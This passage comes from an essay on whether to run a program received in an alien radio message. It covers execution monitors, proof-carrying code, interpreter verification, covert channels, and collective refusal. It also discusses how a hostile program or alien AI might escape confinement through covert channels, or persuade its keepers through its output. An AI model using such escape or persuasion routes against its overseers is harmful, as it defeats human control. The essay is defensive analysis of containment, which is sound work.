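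The tool that edits the program must also restrict jumps, so that the program cannot skip the inserted instructions. Schneider notes that people who rely on this method have to trust that tool.

### What a monitor can enforce

Sometimes the recipients will want to allow an action in some circumstances and not in others. They might let an alien program read a file and send messages to another computer, but forbid it to send anything after reading the file. For this they need an execution monitor, which watches a running program and stops it before a forbidden step.

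This rule is Schneider's first example. His monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the first state it permits every step, and it moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state it permits everything except sending a message, and it ends the run if the program is about to send one.

In 2000 Schneider worked out which policies a monitor of this kind could possibly enforce. He found three conditions that every such policy must meet:

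- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have had.
- Once a partial run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the policy has already broken it after some finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. Put simply, they say that some bad thing never happens.

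The first condition rules out a policy that people often want, that a program should not reveal a secret. Suppose the secret is a number and the program prints 7. This reveals nothing if the program always prints 7, but it reveals the secret if the program prints whatever the secret is. The monitor observes the same run in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. It can enforce a stricter policy, such as never printing anything after reading the secret, but that also stops the program that always prints 7.

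The third condition rules out a guarantee that the program will eventually answer a question. However long the program has been silent, it might still answer later, so there is never a moment when the policy has definitely failed. In Schneider's example of a shop, once the customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop.

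Some policies meet all three conditions and are still impossible to enforce. For example, a monitor can't guarantee that nobody will wait more than ten seconds for a shared printer, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops a program. It could enforce the limit if the wait were measured in program steps instead. The recipients can therefore limit a program to a trillion steps, but they can't guarantee that it will give an answer by a set time.

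A monitor can prevent X in every program, even though no checker can predict X in every program. The earlier wrapper, which runs a Turing machine T and then performs X, shows the difference. A checker must determine beforehand whether T will stop, whereas a monitor only has to compare the next step with the rule. If T stops, the next step is X and the monitor ends the run; otherwise, it never has to intervene. Any program that performs X does so at a definite step, so simulation can confirm X by reaching that step, and a monitor can prevent X by ending the run just before it.

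A program can defeat a checker by containing a copy of it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. This doesn't work against a monitor, even if the program contains a copy of it, because a monitor makes no predictions. A monitor that forbids only X also avoids the false alarms of the cautious checker S, which has to reject some programs that would never have performed X. Under the monitor, those programs run exactly as they would have without it.

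The monitor must recognise every way of performing X. Schneider warns that an ordinary program may have many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that the rule is useless if its author misses one. Finding them all is much easier with an interpreter that has a dozen instructions than with a desktop operating system. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's record of past events.

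Several monitors can run together, and the program must then satisfy all of their rules. Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any weaker one, so recipients who aren't sure exactly what to forbid can forbid more. Schneider points out that the strictest policy permits no runs at all.

### Proofs that come with the program

Monitoring every step takes time. If the recipients had a proof that the program would never break the rule, they could run it without a monitor. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one that somebody else has found is a mechanical task that always finishes, because a proof has finitely many lines.

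Proof-carrying code is based on this difference. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced it as a way for the core of an operating system to accept programs from people it had no reason to trust. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described the method more fully in 1997. It has four steps:

1. The people who will run the code, the consumers, write down a safety policy and publish it.
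2. The supplier calculates a logical statement from the program and the policy. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the statement and sends the proof with the program.
4. The consumers calculate the statement again for themselves and check that the proof really proves it.

Loops are the hard part because a program may repeat one any number of times. The supplier therefore adds an invariant to each loop, a fact that is true at the start of every pass. One of Necula's examples is a machine-code program that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that one register (a storage place in the processor) holds a valid list and another holds a whole number. The proof shows that this is true on the first pass, and that if it is true on one pass, it is true on the next.

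The consumers don't have to trust the supplier. If somebody alters the program or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it succeeds, the program still obeys the policy. An alien sender's motives would not matter either, because a valid proof shows that the program obeys the policy whoever sent it.

However, in Necula's scheme the consumer publishes a safety policy before the sender writes its proof. A sender a hundred light-years away has never seen our policy, and it can't prove that its program won't interfere with a particular kind of network if it doesn't know that such networks exist.

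The sender could still prove something useful. It defines the programming language in the message, so it knows exactly what each instruction is supposed to do, and it could prove that "unpack" stops on every input or never uses more than a certain amount of memory. Almost any cautious reader would ask about these properties, and a sender could guess this without knowing anything about Earth. The recipients don't need the sender's help with networks, since they can leave network access out of the interpreter.

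The recipients would have to learn the sender's logic before they could use such a proof, and they might misunderstand what it claims to prove. The safest course would be to write the statement to be proved themselves, in a logic they already trust, and use the sender's proof as a source of hints. The invariants would be especially useful, because they are hard to find and a wrong one would only make the proof fail. However, the schemes of McConnell and CosmicOS don't provide for proofs, and recipients can't count on getting any.

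### What it costs to trust the interpreter

All of these guarantees depend on the interpreter working as intended. If it has a fault such as an unchecked buffer, a program may be able to do things the language doesn't allow. The recipients would therefore want to prove the interpreter correct.

The best-known such proof is for seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the figures for 2009, when the group finished the first proof. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of the C and none of the assembly. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, though the group thought it could do the job again in less than ten. The researchers found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during verification.

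microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about how people misuse such figures, says that the 200,000 lines include proofs that a computer generated. People wrote 165,000 of them. It puts the work on the seL4 proof itself at 11 person-years, without the cost of proof libraries that others can reuse.

The post also argues that the length of a proof depends more on the specification than on the program, and cites a finding that it grows roughly with the square of the specification's length. The seL4 specification has 4,900 lines, so if an interpreter needed only 500, its proof would have about 1,700 lines by this rule. That is probably too low, because small systems seem to need more than the rule predicts. The smallest system in the post's comparison has a 600-line specification and a proof of about 5,000 lines. The post doesn't claim that the rule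 can predict the effort a new project will take, but a few thousand lines is a more reasonable guess for a small interpreter than seL4's 165,000.

An interpreter may also be easier to verify than a kernel of the same size. microkerneldude says that nearly everything in the seL4 kernel is connected to everything else, so people can't divide the proof into independent parts. In a simple interpreter, the code for addition depends little on the code for comparing two numbers, so people could verify most instructions separately.

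The post gives automatic methods "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon verifying something as complex as seL4. That estimate is about solvers that search for a proof without human guidance. AI models can instead write proofs for a separate program to check. Researchers used Gemini, for example, to obtain formal proofs of the rules that 11 six-state Turing machines follow. Those machines are tiny, so this doesn't show that the same model could verify a kernel. But such a model may reduce the work of writing long formal proofs, and the recipients wouldn't have to trust it, because a small program can check the proofs. They would still have to read the specification themselves to make sure it describes the behaviour they want.

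The record of seL4 since 2009 suggests that such proofs are worth having. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a case in more than 15 years where the verified code failed to meet its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code, and in its assumptions about compilers and hardware. The project has an interest in this result, but it also cites outside researchers who tested CompCert, a verified C compiler. In about six years of processor time, they found no case where the version then under development produced wrong code, although they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

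### What a correct interpreter leaves open

A proof about an interpreter concerns a mathematical model of a computer. The seL4 project says that its proof does not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory, and that even a perfect proof gives "no absolute guarantees about the physical world". The sender of an alien program probably knows nothing about our processors, so it is unlikely to have planned for a particular fault. But a program that runs for years may encounter a fault by chance, and its behaviour would then be unpredictable.

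The model may also leave out things that correctly working hardware does. For example, the seL4 proof of confidentiality excludes timing. Programs on the same computer share its processor time, so one program can pass information to another without sending a message, by affecting how quickly the other runs.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is an early description of this difficulty. Lampson wanted to let a customer use somebody else's program without risking that it would pass the customer's data to its owner. He pointed out that confinement is a constraint people impose on a program when it runs, so it can work on programs that nobody has analysed. But he found that information can get out through storage that programs share, through legitimate records such as the bill for using the computer, and through what he called covert channels, which nobody intended as a means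 of communication. He doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to list every such channel, even in a fairly simple system.

Lampson's main remedies are to isolate the program completely or to control everything it can affect. If neither is practical, people can limit how much information a channel carries. He also requires that a confined program keep no memory between uses, which would stop `delayed` from continuing its count.

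An alien sender is in a worse position to use a covert channel than the owners Lampson had in mind. A covert channel needs a receiver that monitors the signal and can decode it. The sender is light-years away, and if the recipients run one program at a time on a computer with no connections, no other program can receive the signal. The risk is greater if they run several programs from the same message side by side. The sender could have written those programs to decode one another's signals, and together they may be able to do something that the limits prevent each from doing alone.

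The output that people read is also a channel, and it is left open on purpose. No restriction on the interpreter can establish whether a recipe in that output is for a medicine or a poison. Similarly, Lampson says that confinement may stop ordinary software from leaking data, but he saw no general technical way to ensure that it performs as advertised, short of certifying the program itself.

### What tighter limits cost

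Recipients can reduce the remaining risks by tightening the limits, but they then learn less. For example, McConnell's simulation of a planetary system has a thousand bodies. To move the system forward by one step, say one hour, the program has to calculate the pull between each of 499,500 pairs. At about 20 operations per pair, each step takes ten million operations.

| What the interpreter allows | What the recipients can learn |
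|---|---|
| A trillion operations, with 100 megabytes of output | The position of every body each day for about 11 years |
| A billion operations, with the same output | The positions for about four days |
| A trillion operations, with a single yes or no as output | Whether two particular bodies will collide within 11 years |
| No run | The starting positions and velocities, if they can read them |

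The third row limits the program's output but not its computation. A program that can return only yes or no can't print a recipe, threaten anyone or offer a guard a cure for his daughter, but it can still give a wrong answer. The recipients would also learn only about the things in the simulation that they thought to ask about.

An artificial librarian would be much harder to restrict in this way. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each word or part of a word it produces. If the alien librarian worked similarly and had 100 billion parameters, a limit of a trillion operations would allow it about five words. A useful answer of 500 words would need a limit a hundred times higher, and would also be long enough for the program to try to persuade its readers of something.

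## Should recipients refuse to run it, and could a refusal hold?

If nobody runs the program, it can't do anything, however cleverly the sender wrote it. Refusing to run it requires no analysis of the code and no trust in an interpreter. But the recipients lose whatever they would have learned from it, and a refusal protects people only if everyone with a copy refuses.

### Destroy it, keep it or wait

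People who say the recipients should not run an alien program may want them to destroy the message, keep it but never run the program, or keep it and not run the program until they know more.

Hippke and Learned advise people who accept no risk to destroy the message. A later government then can't be tempted to run the program. But destroying the message also destroys its pictures and tables, and nobody can undo that if the sender turns out to have been friendly. It achieves nothing if the transmission repeats, because anyone with a good enough receiver can record it again.

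Recipients who keep the message but never run the program preserve the message's static content. But taken literally, this policy would forbid running the program even after someone proved it harmless.

Waiting avoids that problem and gives people time to get better at judging programs. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 may let them clear a program that they would previously have had to reject. The disadvantages are the delay and the risk that somebody runs a copy in the meantime.

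### What the choice depends on

We can compare the policies by their expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. We use invented numbers below only to show how the comparison works.

Suppose the static content is worth 10 units, a friendly program is worth another 100, and running a hostile one costs 100,000. The chance that the program is hostile is 1%. If the recipients wait, they will eventually prove half of all friendly programs harmless and will never approve a hostile one, but the delay cuts a friendly program's value to 90. Then:

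Run now: 10 + 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100,000 = −891

Wait: 10 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 90 ≈ 55

| Policy | If the chance of malice is 1% | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the message unread | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it, never run the program | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for a proof | 55 | 55 |
| Run the program now | −891 | 100 |

With these values, running the program now is better than never running it if the chance of malice is below about 1 in 1,000, but better than waiting only if the chance is below about 1 in 1,800. Between those figures, recipients should wait if they can and run the program if they can't.

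The size of the benefit matters too. If the chance of malice stays at 1%, a friendly program would have to be worth about 1,840 units, not 100, for running it now to be better than waiting. If waiting were impossible, about 1,010 units would be enough to justify running it.

Nobody knows the real values, and the chance of malice is the hardest to estimate because we have no sample of alien senders. Some people would avoid the estimate by treating human extinction as an infinite loss, so that any chance of it rules out running the program. The same reasoning would rule out looking at the pictures, since one might show how to build something that kills everyone.

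### People run uncertified programs every day

The fact that nobody can certify this program does not by itself show that nobody should run it. Hardly any software on an ordinary phone comes with a proof of correctness. People use it because similar software has worked before, they can usually find out who made it, and a bad program seldom does irreparable damage.

The argument for refusing also needs the premise that the program might do so much harm that even a small chance of it outweighs the likely benefit. Computability theory can't supply this premise, because undecidability has no bearing on how bad an outcome would be.

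Cooper compares the risk of SETI to crossing a road, which people do many times a day despite a small chance of being hit. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty. However, people know roughly how often crossing a road leads to an accident, and each accident harms only a few people. Nobody has ever run an alien program, so there is no similar record from which to estimate the risk, and the worst outcome might be permanent and affect everyone.

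The premise about stakes is also more plausible for some programs than for others. McConnell's "unpack" function, which runs under a step limit and returns only an image, has few ways to do great harm, while an artificial librarian that talks to people for years has many more. Recipients could therefore reasonably run the first and refuse the second without a proof that either is harmless.

### Turchin's proposals

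In his paper on the risks of SETI, Turchin wants to add several rules to the protocols that researchers follow after a detection. Only the finders and a small group of trustees would know exactly where the signal came from. Nobody would publish the whole message or store it on an internet-connected computer. He thinks the source must be kept secret because a private dish one to three metres across could record a strong enough signal.

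Under a policy of refusal, nobody would run a received program, build a machine described in a message, or follow any other instructions in the message. If the message proved dangerous, an international agreement would forbid people to download it again, post it, or own equipment that could receive it, and a satellite would jam the signal.

The ban on following instructions is too broad. It would have stopped Ken Chaffin from decoding *A Sign in Space*, because he followed a rule in the message for moving the pixels. The ban on equipment might cover ordinary radio telescopes and, if the signal is strong, many small dishes. The rule against running programs is much narrower and doesn't depend on either ban.

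Turchin thinks the best protection would be to postpone SETI until humanity has its own superintelligent AI, which could act as an antivirus system, or at least understands AI better. Alexander Panov, another writer on SETI, told him that postponement would not work and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin agrees that postponement is unlikely. In an earlier essay, he made a milder proposal that astronomers keep searching but nobody build or run anything from a message until humanity has its own AI, perhaps in 10 to 30 years.

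He admits that an alien AI with millions of years of development might defeat ours. But our AI could read the alien program's code without running it or talking to it, and search for a proof of harmlessness that a small program could then check.

In the earlier essay, Turchin also estimates the danger by multiplying six guesses, including a 10% chance that other civilisations exist within communication range and a 90% chance that an attack succeeds because somebody eventually runs the program. The result is a 1.6% chance that a hostile message wipes out humanity this century, which he rounds to 1% and considers accurate only to within a factor of ten. That margin of error seems too narrow for a product of six guesses, particularly as he also says that we are probably alone in the visible universe.

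### A case for running it

Turchin also describes a situation in which people should run the program. Suppose that 99% of young civilisations die out, so that humanity has a 1% chance of survival. A message then arrives containing a program with a 50% chance of saving humanity and a 50% chance of killing everyone. Running it would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 50%.

The arithmetic is right. If a program is certain to save everyone or kill everyone, running it improves the odds whenever the chance of rescue is greater than the chance of surviving without it. But if humanity had a 90% chance of surviving alone, running a program with a 50% chance of rescue would cut that to 50%. The case for running it therefore depends on where the two probabilities come from.

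Turchin offers the 1% as an example, but he gives a reason to expect a low figure. If most young civilisations survived and went on to send hostile messages, he argues, the nearest attacker would be much closer to us and could come in person instead of sending a signal. Receiving a hostile message would therefore be evidence that most young civilisations die out. The argument depends on his model of how civilisations spread, for which there is no data. The sender also has an interest in making us pessimistic. Turchin's own list of baits includes a false warning that an enemy threatens humanity, along with an offer of protection. Recipients should therefore estimate their chance of survival from evidence that the sender did not supply.

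The 50% is hard to reconcile with his argument elsewhere in the paper that a program that had taken over a civilisation would use much of that civilisation's energy to send out copies of itself. He estimates that such a civilisation would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If there were one infected civilisation for every ten million healthy ones, about half of all signals would come from infected civilisations.

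But if one civilisation in a thousand was infected, only about one signal in 10,000 would come from a healthy sender. Running the program would then lower humanity's chance of survival from 1% to at most 0.01%. On Turchin's figures, running it helps only if fewer than about one civilisation in 100,000 is infected. The true threshold would be even lower, because most healthy senders would presumably send something other than a program that could save us.

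Turchin limits his case for running the program to people who see signs of an approaching catastrophe and doubt that they can build a safe AI themselves. Recipients who are not yet in that position can study the program and keep it as a last resort. His case is therefore a reason against destroying the message or promising never to run it, but not a reason to run it on arrival.

### How many people have to refuse

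A careful decision by one group may make little difference if many others have the message. Suppose that n recipients decide independently, and that each has a probability p of running the program. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1% chance of running the program, the chance that at least one runs it is about 63%. The same calculation gives the chance that a program escapes within 100 years if it has a 1% chance of escaping each year.

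| Recipients | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance | Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

Turchin expects that if tens of thousands of people had the message, someone would run the program out of curiosity, even without bait. With 10,000 recipients, keeping the chance that anyone runs it below 1% would require each recipient's chance of running it to be no more than about one in a million.

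Real recipients would differ, and this usually makes a refusal less likely to hold. If 99 people would never run the program and one certainly would, the average chance is still 1%, but somebody is certain to run it. A few enthusiasts may therefore matter more than everyone else's caution.

Recipients may also influence one another. If all 100 follow the advice of one committee, which has a 1% chance of approving the program, the chance that anyone runs it is also 1%. The message might also have a 10% chance of containing very good bait. If each recipient then has a 10% chance of running the program, and nobody runs it without the bait, each recipient's overall chance is still 1%. But the chance that at least one runs it is about 10%, compared with 63% if they decided independently.

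Rivalry can instead make every country more likely to run the program. Turchin imagines a country that receives a message and swears not to run the program in it. Other countries can't check whether it is keeping its oath, so they hurry to get the message themselves. In his earlier essay, he also says they would take the oath as a sign that the first country had already gained an advantage and wanted to keep it.

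If the other recipients have a 63% chance of running the program, a group that decides to run it raises the chance to 100%. With the invented numbers above and a 1% chance of malice, that would be a bad decision, though some recipients will argue that they may as well run the program because somebody else will. Their argument is stronger for a group that would gain by being first, but everyone would bear the risk.

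### Recipients who all mean well

Somebody may run the program even if no recipient is greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who could each do something that would affect everyone. Each wants to do it only if it would be good overall, but they have to estimate its value and they make mistakes. The most optimistic person's estimate then effectively decides whether it is done, and the larger the group, the more that person is likely to have overestimated.

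In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose running the program is a bad idea, with a true value of −1. A single recipient then has about a 16% chance of wrongly estimating the value as positive. The chance that at least one recipient makes this mistake and runs the program is about 50% with four recipients and 58% with five.

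One remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when the information itself is dangerous, because the disagreement is about whether to share it. Sending the alien program to others for a second opinion would increase the number of people who could run it.

People who can't talk to each other can still be more cautious. Each should ask how good the action is likely to be, supposing everyone else has decided against it. In one example, the action's true value is as likely to be positive as negative. The best policy for two people is then for each to act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four people the threshold rises to 1.

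People can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. National laws may not be enough, since the most optimistic country can still run the program alone. Bostrom and colleagues describe a more encouraging case from biology. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists stopped their experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until participants at a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

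This was a refusal to act until more was known, and it worked for most of a year. But the people who had to refuse belonged to one profession and needed laboratories. Once a working interpreter for an alien message was available, anyone with an ordinary computer might be able to run the program.

Pessimists can also act alone. Somebody who destroys the only copy of a friendly message deprives everyone of it, and a country that jams the signal might do the same. But if there are many copies, one person who keeps a copy can defeat a plan to destroy them all.

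Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that lone dissenters have sometimes been right. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disapproved. They reply that people may remember such successes better than the failures, and that the bias towards acting would be real even if acting alone had done more good than harm in the past. A dissenter who wants to run an alien program may also be right, but running it by mistake could be much harder to correct than leaking documents.

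### Open data and no rule about running it

The SETI community's own principles encourage people to share a message widely. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026), dated 1 June, replaces a 2010 version. Under it, discoverers should promptly report a confirmed detection to the public, other scientists and the United Nations, along with the underlying data and "any detected information content".

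| | Turchin's proposals | The 2026 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| The message | Don't publish it in full | Report any content found |
| The recordings | Keep them off computers with an internet connection | Store them in at least two places and give scientists access |
| The signal's frequency | Jam it if the message is dangerous | Seek international protection for it |
| Programs in the message | Nobody runs them | No rule |

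The declaration does not mention software or running programs. It calls for "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data", and for "precautionary protocols" along with tamper-proof records. In context, both phrases seem to concern loss or alteration of the evidence rather than harm to people. Garrett told Cooper in January that the draft didn't expressly address the risk of a harmful message, although its archiving instructions would reduce it indirectly. Secure storage may help prevent an accident, but giving researchers access increases the number of people who could run a program.

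Under the declaration, nobody should reply to a signal until international consultations, through the United Nations and similar bodies, have considered whether to respond and what to say. But researchers who ran an alien AI that came with the signal, and talked to it in their own laboratory, would not be transmitting anything, so the declaration does not call for international consultation before they do so.

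The declaration is voluntary. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the drafting group decided against having organisations sign it, and preferred to treat it as the shared responsibility of the SETI community. According to a press release from the International Academy of Astronautics (2026), more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved. Garrett and colleagues describe sending invitations to more than 350 people and getting 30 responses on the content of the August 2025 draft.

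The community could still add a rule about programs without changing the declaration's main text. It promises further guidelines, a code of conduct and a committee to advise after a detection. Garrett asks whether confirming a signal and deciding how to handle its content should be two separate decisions, though he doesn't propose specific measures. The code of conduct could ask researchers to consult widely before running a received program, as they must before replying. They could follow this rule and still publish all their data.

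### People outside the agreement

Such a rule would not bind everyone who could receive the signal. Garrett points out that neither governments nor companies are parties to the declaration. Some large companies have the computing power, AI systems and engineers to work on a message by themselves, and a few have networks of ground stations. They would not have to tell anyone what they found.

Earlier writers worried mainly about governments. Garrett reports that Wisian and Traphagan warned in 2020 that a state might try to monopolise communication with the aliens. Wright, Haramia and Swiney replied that a monopoly was unlikely and that openness offered better protection than secrecy. Garrett also prefers openness, but adds that a message with useful content creates a different contest, in which many groups may have the same recording and each wants to be the first to decode and apply it. Groups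 that hurry have an advantage over groups that take care, so those most eager to run a program may also be the least likely to wait for a proof that it is harmless.

Secrecy would reduce the number of recipients, but it would probably come too late. Other observatories need the details of a signal to confirm it, and they would probably receive them before anyone knew that the signal contained a message. Openness would let more people run the program, but it would also let others check a hasty decoding and warn of dangers that the first group missed.

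The recipients may be able to control the interpreter for longer than the recording, because nobody could run the program until somebody had worked out the alien programming language and written an interpreter for it. Thousands of people had the data from *A Sign in Space*, yet nobody understood the image for a year, and an alien programming language might take much longer.

Whoever wrote the first interpreter could keep it private while others studied the program, or could publish a version that limits the number of steps and can't connect to a network. The easiest way to run the program would then also be one of the safer ways. A government or company with enough skill could remove the limits or write its own interpreter, but a curious person with a laptop would probably use the version that already worked.
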